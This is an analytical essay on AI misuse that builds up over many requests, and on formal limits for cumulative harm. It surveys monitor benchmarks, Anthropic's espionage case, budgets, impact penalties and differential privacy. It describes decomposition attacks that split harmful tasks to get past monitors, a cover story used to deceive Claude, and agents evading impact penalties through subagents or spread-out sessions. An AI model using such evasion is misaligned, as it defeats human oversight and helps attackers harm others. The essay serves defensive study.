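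Operators can link accounts by behaviour without asking for identity documents, but this can group unrelated people together, especially if two accounts are grouped because each is linked to a third. Suppose an operator compares every pair among 100,000 unrelated accounts and wrongly links one pair in 200,000. Each account then has 0.5 false links on average. If the operator treats every connected group as one actor, the average account ends up in a group of about two.

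If one in 50,000 pairs of accounts is linked by mistake, each account has two false links on average, and about 80% of the accounts join into a single group. This result from random network theory assumes that the errors are independent. Chains of ownership are less prone to this problem because a company can have at most two owners with 50% each, while an account can share an internet address, a payment service or a style of prompt with any number of strangers.

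An operator can reduce such errors by requiring several independent kinds of evidence, as Anthropic says it did, but this also makes it easier for a careful evader to keep its accounts from being linked. The operator can also start with a mild response, such as slowing the linked accounts and asking their owners to identify themselves. An immediate ban on everyone using a reseller would also cut off customers who had nothing to do with the distillation.

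## Experiments and incidents in AI use across many episodes and users

Even an operator that links accounts correctly needs to know how much risk builds up across all the activity on those accounts. Developers mostly test an AI model one *episode* at a time, meaning a single conversation or task from start to finish. A model can pass nearly all of these tests and still cause harm across a whole deployment, because rare failures become likely with enough use and a user can split a harmful task into several requests or episodes that each look harmless.

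### One failure in a million runs

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious failure on each run. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, which is about 63% for a million runs.

| Runs | Expected failures | Chance of at least one, if independent | Union bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.995% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 10% |
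| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% | 100% |

The last column holds even if the runs aren't independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances (the *union bound*). The bound is close to the figure for independent runs when the sum is small, but at a million runs it is 100%, the maximum for any probability.

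It is doubtful that copies of one model fail independently, because they share the same weights and often the same software. Suppose a deployment consists of a million runs, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that an update contains a flaw that makes all of them fail. The chance of at least one failure is then also one in a million. If instead exactly one run in every million fails, at least one failure is certain. Both cases average one failure per million runs, so this average doesn't determine the chance of at least one failure, which can be anywhere from one in a million to 100%.

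A developer who wants to keep the chance of any failure below 1% over a million runs, whatever the dependence between them, needs a failure rate of less than one in 100 million per run. Ordinary testing can't establish a rate that low, because *n* independent tests without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. The developer would need 300 million such tests. A thousand tests without a failure are consistent with a rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million runs.

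### Forecasts from smaller samples

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to get more information out of a small test. The method estimates the probability of a harmful answer to each query, rather than just recording whether the model gave one, since a model that refuses a request may still answer it once in 10,000 attempts. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and those probabilities tend to rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows.

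The method converts each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly with that score. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-100-million chance (10⁻⁸) of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). If this trend continues, the exponent halves with each tenfold increase in queries, giving 10⁻² for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries would probably produce no harmful answers, but a deployment of 100,000 would probably include a query that produces one about one time in ten.

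Jones and colleagues tested a risk-forecasting method on Claude models, using up to 100,000 generated requests for information about each of 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across the sample sizes they tried, the method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores were normally distributed. They also found that the chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even when no single query is likely to produce one.

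Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses harmful answers worded differently. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of any harmful answer by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of each model and correcting for the difference. They found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts.

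Angell and colleagues then used some of their queries to predict the worst risk among the rest, and the predictions were good. But the queries were 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, divided at random, so most of the unseen queries were rewordings of the same requests as the queries used to make the predictions.

Model behavior was harder to forecast on real prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used Jones and colleagues' method on user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

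They explain that a small test may not contain a rare kind of input. In one of their artificial experiments, an especially effective kind of prompt made up 0.32% of prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually included none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually included at least one. A line fitted to the common prompts describes only those prompts, and a better formula wouldn't help if the two kinds are largely unrelated. Jones and colleagues generated their queries from a single instruction per substance, so they probably encountered fewer rare inputs like these. People trying to misuse a model look for unusual inputs, so the later result is a strong reason not to rely on such forecasts for deliberate misuse.

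Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until its worst failures match the forecast. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts and by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. The language models they trained had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports how OpenAI compared forecasts of a new model's misbehaviour with its actual behaviour after release. OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write the next reply, and used another model to count the bad replies. It analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

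That figure is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, although they did better for most of the rates that changed substantially. The largest error was for a form of cheating that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations but occurred at 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real system, which engineers may be able to fix.

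They also aimed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour only if these occurred in at least about 3 of every 100,000 cases, some 30 times the rate of a one-in-a-million failure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that this kind of simulation becomes uninformative when events are rare enough.

### Requests that look harmless on their own

All of these forecasts start from the probability that a single answer is harmful. If a user splits a harmful task so that every answer is harmless on its own, each of those probabilities is zero, and so is their sum. To catch this, the monitor has to assess whether the answers are harmful in combination.

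AI researchers call splitting a harmful task into several requests a *decomposition attack*. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduced DecompBench, a test set of 253 harmful tasks in eight categories. An AI model divided each task into three to nine requests, with an average of six.

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 configurations of monitors that read an agent's conversation and score how suspicious it is, using about 6,200 simulated transcripts. Some transcripts covered divided tasks, with harmless tasks for comparison, and others covered instructions that an attacker had hidden in material the agent read.

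They measured overall detection by the *AUC*, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They also measured the share of harmful transcripts that a monitor flagged at some point while flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones.

Pramod and colleagues added a measure that depends on when the monitor raises its flag, since the other two do not. They defined a *harm window*, which opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when the agent carries out the user's final goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window. The table shows the results for divided tasks with four monitors built on Google's Gemma 4 model.

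| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag in the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's current action, given the conversation so far | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages picked out from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

The monitors could tell harmful conversations from harmless ones but were poor at identifying when the harm began. Most of the mistimed flags came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early flag still prevents the harm if the operator stops the agent, so these figures don't mean that half of the attacks succeeded. But the operator would then be stopping a user before the agent had done anything wrong, and would find it hard to justify this from the transcript.

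Some of the apparent mistiming may come from the labels, since an AI model decided where each window opened. When Pramod and colleagues had 40 transcripts labelled a second time, the two labels matched exactly only 67.5% of the time. Allowing flags up to four messages early raised the share in the window by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they checked. But they chose the alarm thresholds using the same transcripts they reported on, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would be in use.

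Surprisingly, a monitor with no memory of earlier messages still reached an AUC of 0.90 (first row of the table), so many of these tasks must have included a step that looked bad by itself. Reading the whole conversation helped, but the test is weaker evidence about tasks divided more carefully.

In one test, the agent refused the request at the point where it would first have done something harmful. The monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts on most models.

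As with intrusion detectors, false alarms would be a bigger problem in real use, where attacks are rare. If 100 of a million conversations contained a divided task, a monitor that caught 94% of them and flagged 10% of the rest would raise about 100,000 alarms, of which 94 would be correct. No company could have staff read all the flagged conversations, but it could run a second, more expensive check on them.

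### An espionage campaign in September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using its Claude Code tool to break into computer networks. The group, which Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

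The attackers built software that divided each operation into small technical tasks for Claude, each of which "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". They also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms testing their clients' defences. Their software, rather than Claude, tracked the overall operation and combined results from different sessions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per target.

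According to Anthropic, the campaign was eventually detected because the activity was sustained. This suggests that the accumulated activity exposed the attackers when individual requests had not. The company then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the affected organisations. Anthropic did not say how long the campaign had been running before it was detected, which measure detected it, or how many innocent customers showed similar activity.

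The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that Anthropic had published no *indicators of compromise* for the campaign, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, a commentary by academics, makes the same complaint. Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with organisations that have information-sharing agreements with it.

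Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, said it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and how often people had to intervene. Klein agreed that people had done the hardest part, which was building the software that directed Claude. Anthropic originally wrote in its summary that Claude made thousands of requests per second. It corrected this the day after publication to thousands of requests, often several per second.

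These objections mostly concern how new and how automated the campaign was, and they don't refute the claim about divided tasks. But outsiders can't judge how innocent the individual tasks looked without seeing the prompts. The attackers also lied about who they were, so the case doesn't show whether dividing the work would have worked without the cover story.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, wondered why a state-backed group would use an American company's model, where it was likely to be caught, instead of a private one. She suggested it may have wanted to be seen. Alternatively, more cautious groups may use private models, in which case Anthropic would never learn about them.

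### Simulations and real attackers

Simulated transcripts, like staged network attacks, let researchers count both missed attacks and false alarms. But Pramod and colleagues used a single Gemma model to write all the agent replies and tool results they added to existing test material, and in their main tests nobody adjusted an attack to get past the monitor. Each transcript also contained the whole task in one conversation. The attackers in the espionage case split their task across sessions, so a monitor that read one session at a time would have had less evidence to judge from.

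Incident reports show what real attackers do, but like court decisions, they leave out anyone who escaped notice. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards or its investigators had identified all of these accounts, so a detection rate can't be calculated from that number. Anthropic also decides which cases to publish, and it describes the ones in its 2026 report as the most notable and novel rather than typical.

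The simulations therefore can't show that monitors would have caught the espionage campaign sooner, and an AUC of 0.95 can't be confirmed from that one campaign. A provider could partly fill this gap by having its own testers run divided tasks through the live service, across several sessions and accounts, without telling the people who review the alarms. It could then measure how often its monitoring misses the testers' tasks.

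### Monitoring across sessions, users and providers

Attackers have continued to divide their work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the approach the company reported in November 2025 has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. One group saved its list of targets and standing instructions between sessions so each new session could continue where the last had stopped, which means it kept more history than a monitor that starts afresh with every conversation.

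The table sets out what a monitor could catch with different records.

| Record available | Division it could reveal | Division it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | Pieces within that conversation | A new conversation for each piece |
| One account's recent requests | Pieces in several conversations | Older requests and other accounts |
| All accounts at one provider | Pieces in several accounts, if something links them | Work done with another company's model |
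| Shared records from several providers | Pieces sent to different companies | Models on the attacker's own computers |

Kothamasu and colleagues describe a proposal of the second kind, in which a monitor keeps each user's last *k* requests and checks whether they add up to something harmful. This is a lookback window measured in requests instead of days. With *k* = 50, an attacker could send 50 unrelated requests between one piece of a harmful task and the next, so the window would never contain two pieces.

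Keeping more history isn't always enough either. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden task over a series of proposed changes to a computer program. Monitors that were only given more of the history missed the task, and only a monitor that tracked how suspicion was building up caught it.

Some patterns appear only when a provider compares accounts. This was true of the coordinated accounts that Anthropic banned for copying Claude's abilities. In a later case, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day. That averages fewer than 860 per account, a volume that an ordinary business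 might also send.

Stolen credentials make it harder to tell which requests come from the same person. In 2026 Anthropic found a politically motivated hacker who had worked for a month using only stolen API keys, which identify paying customers to the service. The hacker switched between keys, and their traffic mixed with the rightful owners' traffic. A monitor that adds up requests by key would divide the hacker's work among several customers and might flag an innocent customer for part of it.

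More complete records also intrude further on people's privacy. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", and one that tracks users over long periods has to store what millions of people have asked about their health, work and relationships. In the OpenAI study, Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who had allowed it, left out temporary chats and business customers, and removed information that linked conversations to accounts. These steps protect users, but they also make it impossible to see that one person's separate conversations belong to the same task.

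A provider could store less by keeping a running suspicion score for each account and deleting the conversations. It could still spot a user who often made slightly suspicious requests, but it could not link two ordinary requests, made months apart, that were parts of the same plan, because that requires their content. Deleting the conversations after a set period instead would create another lookback window that an attacker could wait out.

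No single company can see all the work of an attacker who spreads it over several providers. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only the use of Claude, and its 2026 report describes a criminal group that stole a software vendor's keys for several companies' models at once. Companies already exchange information about attackers they have identified, which helps them find the same people elsewhere. But each company must first notice something suspicious in its own share of the work. To catch a task whose pieces look harmless at every company, they would have to pool the records of users none of them suspects.

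## Formal specifications that limit cumulative harm

A monitor that scores how suspicious a conversation looks will sometimes be wrong. If a rule is precise enough, engineers can instead prove that no sequence of permitted actions breaks it, however someone divides the work. Among legal devices, a limit on a running total is the easiest to state precisely enough for such a proof, and a broad standard such as "abusive" is the hardest.

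### A running total with a proof

Suppose each action has a measured harm of zero or more. A *cumulative budget* is a cap, *B*, on the sum of those harms. Before each action, a monitor adds that action's harm to the total so far and allows the action only if the new total is at most *B*.

The total starts at zero and no permitted action can take it above *B*, so it never exceeds *B*, however many actions the agent takes. The proof does not depend on the agent's motives or how it chooses its actions, so an agent cannot get past the limit by tracking the total and planning around it.

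Small design errors can break this guarantee. If the monitor checks two $2,000 payments at the same moment against a running total of $8,000, each appears to fit a $10,000 budget, but together they exceed it. The monitor must therefore check and update the total in a single operation. If costs can be negative, an agent could do $1 million of damage and $1 million of unrelated good, and its total would be zero. The monitor also has to set the charge before the action happens, so when the cost is uncertain, it must charge an upper bound on the cost.

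The same method works for rare failures. Suppose the monitor has an upper limit on each action's chance of causing a serious failure, given everything that has happened so far, and stops the agent before these limits add up to more than 1%. If each limit is correct, the chance of any serious failure is at most 1%, by the same reasoning as the union bound.

### A 30-day limit in temporal logic

Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015), in *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations*, added sums to *metric first-order temporal logic*, a formal language for rules about events over time. Their example limits a user's credit card withdrawals to $10,000 in 31 days. A similar limit on cash deposits over 30 days would be:

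□ ∀*u* ∀*s*. [SUM*ₐ* *a*. ◆[0,30) deposit(*u*, *a*)](*s*; *u*) → *s* ≤ 10,000

The square means "at every moment". The diamond and the interval after it select deposits in the lookback window, which covers today and the previous 29 days. The formula groups these deposits by customer, *u*, and requires each customer's sum, *s*, to be at most $10,000. The choice of *u* therefore implicitly sets the attribution rule.

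Read literally, this formula misses the simplest kind of structuring. It collects pairs of customers and amounts into a set, and a set contains each pair only once. Three deposits of $9,000 on three different days therefore add up to $9,000. In an example from Basin and colleagues, Bob withdraws 9 and 3, then another 3 later, and the sum comes to 12 instead of 15. They solve this by attaching extra information to each event, such as the time. A unique transaction number, *i*, also works:

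□ ∀*u* ∀*s*. [SUM*ₐ* *a*, *i*. ◆[0,30) deposit(*u*, *a*, *i*)](*s*; *u*) → *s* ≤ 10,000

A proof that a bank's software correctly implements the earlier formula would be valid, but the three deposits would still pass.

Basin and colleagues built a program that checks such rules. It ran faster than PostgreSQL, a widely used database, and slower than a specialised data-stream tool, though within the same order of magnitude. Such a program must store 30 days of deposits so that it can drop each one when it expires, while a lifetime cap needs only one running total per customer.

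### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Preventing a violation is harder than reporting it, because a monitor has to check each step in advance and halt the system if the step would break the rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out which policies such a monitor can enforce if it has only the record of steps so far. Whether a run of the system complies must not depend on other possible runs. Every violation must also become apparent after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later may excuse it. Policies of this kind are *safety properties*, which require that some specified bad thing never happens.

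A budget *B* on total harm qualifies if no action's harm is negative, because a total that has passed *B* never comes back down. A cap *c* on the long-run average harm per action does not qualify, because enough harmless actions could always bring the average back down, so the monitor can never declare a violation. The monitor could enforce a stricter rule, such as a total of at most *ct* after *t* actions, but this would stop some runs that the original rule allows.

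A monitor that can only halt a system also can't enforce a duty to act. In Schneider's example, once a seller has taken payment, the monitor can block every action except delivery, but it can't make the seller deliver. Similarly, it can keep an agent from starting new work until the agent has repaired damage, but it can't guarantee the repair. A monitor that can also take actions can enforce more, since it might carry out the repair itself.

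Schneider pointed out that even some safety properties are unenforceable, because the monitor can't stop the events that violate them. A rule might say that no user may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. The monitor can halt a program, but it can't stop time from passing. Cumulative harm can raise the same problem. If an agent opens a valve that leaks a litre a minute, blocking the agent's later actions doesn't stop the leak. The monitor would have to count the whole future leak against the budget before letting the agent open the valve.

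### Combinations that no sum can catch

Adding up a risk score for each act works badly when acts are harmless alone but dangerous together. Suppose ingredients X and Y are dangerous only in combination, and a monitor blocks any purchase that would bring the total score above 10. If each purchase scores 6, the monitor blocks the pair, but it also blocks a harmless second purchase of X. If each scores 5, it allows the pair. To block only the dangerous pair, the rule has to refer to the combination itself.

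*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalised a rule for analysts at financial firms, who must not have inside information about two competing clients. Such rules had the force of law in Britain at the time. The model sorts companies into conflict classes, such as banks and oil companies. An analyst may open any file unless they have already opened one about a different company in the same class. After reading about Oil Company A, they can still read about Bank A but not about Oil Company B. If they had started with Oil Company B, the system would have denied them access to Oil Company A.

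Brewer and Nash proved that under this rule nobody can open the files of two companies in the same class. Once someone opens one company's file, it goes on their record, and the rule refuses any request for the other company's file. A firm that advises five competing car makers therefore needs at least five analysts. Even five may not be enough if the firm also advises two competing oil companies, because all five analysts could choose the same one, leaving nobody able to work for the other.

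Two analysts can still get around this rule against reading competitors' files. One reads Oil Company A's file and copies it into Bank A's file, where a colleague who covers Oil Company B can read it. Brewer and Nash therefore barred people from writing to one company's file while they could read confidential information about another. In *On the Chinese Wall Model*, Kessler (1992) pointed out that this lets each person write to only one object, and only early on, and proposed a looser version that adds walls as information moves.

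*Chinese Wall Security Policy Model*, a later book chapter, says that the original proof has a major flaw, which it traces to a 1989 paper by Lin. The model also puts each company in a single conflict class, but real conflicts can overlap. A supermarket may compete with a bank in credit cards and with a pharmacy in medicines, even though the bank and the pharmacy don't compete with each other.

The basic access rule is easy to enforce because the monitor needs only a record of who has opened what. Fixing everyone's permissions in advance is harder because the number of permitted combinations grows quickly. Brewer and Nash counted 27 for three classes of three companies each, and ten classes of ten would give ten billion.

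Requests to an AI model don't come sorted into classes. Even if they were sorted into 1,000 kinds, there would be 499,500 pairs, about 166 million sets of three and about 1.4 quadrillion sets of six, so nobody could assess every combination in advance. Six is the average number of requests per harmful task in DecompBench.

If experts supply a list of dangerous combinations, a monitor can record which parts each user has obtained and refuse to provide the last one. This provably prevents any user from completing a listed combination within the monitored system. The proof does not cover unlisted combinations, and a user may be able to find the last part elsewhere.

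### The tax tests as questions about an agent

American judges treat the steps of a tax scheme as a single transaction if the parties were bound to take the later steps, if one step would have been pointless without another, or if they planned the result from the outset. Applying these tests to an AI agent means determining whether it was committed to the later steps and whether it would have taken one step without another, and inferring whether it planned the result.

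| Question | What a checker needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Had the agent already committed itself to the later action? | Records of scheduled tasks, contracts and instructions to other agents | The agent may leave its plan unrecorded |
| Would it have taken the earlier action if the later one had been impossible? | Repeated runs with the later action blocked | The agent may behave differently in a test |
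| How likely is it that the actions belong to one harmful plan? | A model of harmful and innocent plans | The model may leave out the real plan |

A monitor can enforce a rule about recorded commitments exactly, because the record is part of the run. Counterfactual dependence, meaning whether the agent would have taken an earlier action if a later one were unavailable, falls outside Schneider's class of enforceable policies because it depends on runs that never happened. A judge has to imagine what a taxpayer would have done, but a developer can often restore an agent's saved state, block the later action and run the agent again. If the agent takes the earlier action in 90 of 100 runs when the later one is available and in 10 of 100 when it isn't, the two are strongly linked, though this is a statistical estimate and not a proof.

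Inferring a plan also gives only a probability, and most alarms will be false if harmful plans are rare. Suppose one user in 10,000 is following a harmful plan, and each of three otherwise independent steps is ten times as likely from that user as from an innocent one. An alarm after all three steps would still be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

### Actions outside the count

All these proofs cover only actions that the monitor records under the right label. Schneider's example is a rule that forbids a program to send messages after reading a file. To enforce it, the designer has to identify every way of sending a message, including obscure ones deep in the system. If unrecorded actions cause harm of *M*, the limit on total harm rises from *B* to *B* + *M*, and the proof doesn't limit *M*.

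Brewer and Nash warned against keeping a separate history for each combination of user and program, because a user could then open competing companies' files through two different programs. An AI agent that gets a new budget for every session could similarly evade a cumulative limit by spreading its actions across sessions.

A shared allowance stops agents from exceeding the total limit *B* by delegating to subagents. If each agent gives its subagents part of its own allowance, the amount already spent plus all the remaining allowances always equals *B*. This works only if every agent and subagent must act through the system that keeps the count.

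AI researchers have run into a harder version of this problem with *impact penalties*, which reduce an agent's reward according to how much it changes its surroundings. The designer has to choose a baseline against which to measure the change. Suppose an agent takes one litre of water from a tank at each of 100 steps. Under a fixed baseline, such as the starting state or a world where the agent never acted, the tank ends up 100 litres short. A *stepwise baseline* compares acting now with doing nothing now, so the difference it measures at each step is never more than one litre.

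Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind had good reasons for proposing a stepwise baseline in 2018. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is also penalized for changes that other people make, which gives it a reason to stop them. Using a world where the agent never acted as the baseline removes that incentive but creates another. In one of their examples, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so after collecting the reward, the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Under a stepwise baseline, it gains nothing by doing so because the vase is already safe when it makes its next choice.

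Alexander Turner and colleagues used a similar comparison in *attainable utility preservation*, which penalizes an action based on how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals.

A stepwise baseline works like a lookback window of one step. Penalties still add up over the run, so whether splitting a change into small steps lowers the total depends on the penalty formula. If the penalty is proportional to the change, one change of 10 incurs the same total penalty as ten changes of 1. If it is the square of the change, the large change incurs a penalty of 100 and the ten small ones a total of 10. If the designer ignores changes below 2 as noise, the small ones incur no penalty.

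A stepwise penalty can also miss delayed effects. Once an agent has lit a slow fuse, the explosion will happen whether or not the agent does anything more, so the penalty has to include the predicted explosion when the agent lights the fuse.

In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, showed that an agent could evade a stepwise impact penalty by building a subagent. The subagent keeps working whether the main agent acts or stays idle, so comparing the two at each step shows almost no difference. The main agent can also restrict itself so that its abilities appear unchanged while the subagent becomes more powerful. The penalty for building the subagent may be small compared with the effects of what the subagent does later. An allowance shared with registered subagents solves this problem for them, but not for an ordinary-looking program the agent writes or a person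 it persuades to act for it.

### Human reviewers and learned judges

Some harms have no agreed measure. Tax law deals with this through general anti-avoidance rules, and an AI developer can likewise ask a reviewer whether a series of actions defeats the purpose of the developer's rules. Proving the reviewer right would require a formal definition of that purpose.

A developer can, however, measure how often a *learned judge*, an AI model trained to make such decisions, agrees with experts. This test gives only a statistical limit on the judge's error rate, and only for cases like those tested. An agent seeking approval may look for unusual cases or keep trying. If 1% of the ways of presenting a harmful plan get past the judge, an agent that makes 100 independent attempts will probably succeed at least once, so the developer also needs to limit the number of attempts.

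Human reviewers can ask questions and draw on wider knowledge, but a plausible story can mislead them too. They are also slow. At five minutes per case, one person can review about 100 cases in a working day, so a service with a million actions a day would need about 10,000 reviewers to check them all.

A cumulative budget can make better use of reviewers' time. The monitor lets an agent use up to *B*, then pauses it until a person has examined everything it has done since the last review. If reviewers renew the budget *r* times, the total is at most (*r* + 1)*B*. The proof covers only this total, so reviewers must judge whether the agent used the budget acceptably. If they approve every request, the budget resets each time.

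### Ten thousand questions about a database

The most successful formal limit on cumulative harm protects people's privacy when researchers publish statistics about them. A hospital might refuse to say whether Alice has a disease but still publish counts. If it reports that 41 patients on a ward have the disease, and that 40 do when Alice is left out, anyone who sees both counts knows that Alice has it.

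Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that small random errors in the answers don't necessarily solve the problem. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues explain the result in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (2020) using a database of *n* people, each with one yes-or-no secret. An attacker who knows everything else about these people asks how many in various groups have a "yes". If the attacker can ask about every possible group, and each answer is off by less than 5% of *n*, the attacker can recover at least 80% of the secrets.

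To do this, the attacker picks any set of guesses that fits all the answers. These guesses can be wrong about at most 20% of the people. If they were wrong about more, then more than 10% of the people would share the same kind of error, such as a guess of "no" when the truth is "yes". The attacker has asked about exactly that group, and for that question the true count and the count implied by the guesses would differ by more than 10% of *n*. But each count differs from the hospital's answer by at most 5% of *n*, so they can't be that far apart.

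This attack needs 2ⁿ questions, which is impractical for a large database. Dinur and Nissim's more efficient attack uses random questions, and the number needed grows only in proportion to *n*, but the errors must be well below √*n* (100 for a database of 10,000 people). Cohen and colleagues report that some of their group successfully attacked Diffix, a family of commercial systems designed to prevent reconstruction. A much larger demonstration by the US Census Bureau in 2018 led it to adopt *differential privacy* for the 2020 census.

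Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect the published answers. A method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases that differ in one person's record and any set of possible outcomes, the probability of those outcomes with one database is at most *e*^ε times their probability with the other, plus δ. If ε is 0.01 and δ is zero, one person's record can change the probability of any answer by only about 1%. A hospital publishing a count can achieve this by adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε, or 100 people.

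Suppose researchers ask 10,000 questions at ε = 0.01. The basic method simply adds up the values of ε, giving 100. Since *e*¹⁰⁰ is about 3 × 10⁴³, this guarantees essentially no privacy. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, set out a tighter bound for *k* questions, known as advanced composition:

ε(*e*^ε − 1)*k* + ε√(2*k* ln(1/δ))

With δ at one in a million, the two parts are 1.005 and 5.257, which add up to about 6.3. That is much better than 100 but still a weak guarantee, because one person's record could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of more than 500. To keep the total at 1, the hospital could allow 100 questions under the basic method or about 337 under the tighter formula.

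The formula gives a lower total because each answer can be evidence for or against Alice having the disease. Much of this evidence cancels out, so for small ε the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions. The δ allows for the rare case in which too little cancels.

However, this formula assumes that the hospital fixes the number of questions and the ε of each one in advance. Researchers often decide as they go and may stop when they see an interesting answer. Rogers and colleagues therefore introduced the *privacy filter*, which halts the questions before the total exceeds a set budget. They proved that simple addition still works when researchers choose each ε after seeing earlier answers, but putting the values actually used into the tighter formula does not always work. They found a valid filter with the same growth rate as the tighter formula but larger constants.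 *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) then matched the constants too.

A filter needs a budget set in advance. Rogers and colleagues also studied a *privacy odometer*, which gives an upper limit on the privacy loss so far without a preset budget. They proved that in some cases this limit can't be as tight as a filter's.

More exact accounting, which uses the whole distribution of each question's possible privacy loss instead of a single number, can also fail against someone who adapts. Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, showed that, excluding some unusual cases, such a filter is safe for every budget only if all the permitted questions and their combinations can be ranked from less to more revealing. Otherwise, a researcher may be able to use an earlier answer to choose between two questions that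 can't be ranked, so that every sequence of questions fits the budget but the strategy as a whole exceeds it. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) gives a condition under which two steps are enough for this to happen.

Regehr and colleagues also proved that, for a widely used version of this filter, the true ε and δ exceed the intended ones by at most a factor that grows as a power of logarithms.

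Differential privacy works so well because researchers could define the harm without referring to who asks a question or why. All users can share one privacy budget, so dividing the questions among ten accounts gains nothing. A hospital, for example, controls access to its data and chooses the noise, so it can calculate the privacy loss from each answer before giving it. The composition theorems cover every combination of answers, including those nobody has thought of, so nobody has to list the dangerous ones.

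The definition compares runs on two databases, so it is not a safety property in Schneider's sense. The filter instead enforces a limit on a running total, which is a safety property and is strict enough to guarantee privacy.

The guarantee still depends on what the hospital counts. If another hospital holds Alice's record and has a separate budget, her privacy losses add up without anyone tracking the total. The noise also makes the answers less accurate, and the hospital must stop answering when the budget runs out. Few harms from AI systems are as easy to define as privacy loss. A bank can add up an agent's payments exactly, but nobody can calculate in advance how much one conversation will contribute to manipulating someone.

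### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs about AI systems that act in the physical world, based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Critics including Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds doubt that this will work. Nora Ammann, one of the framework's co-authors, replied to them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

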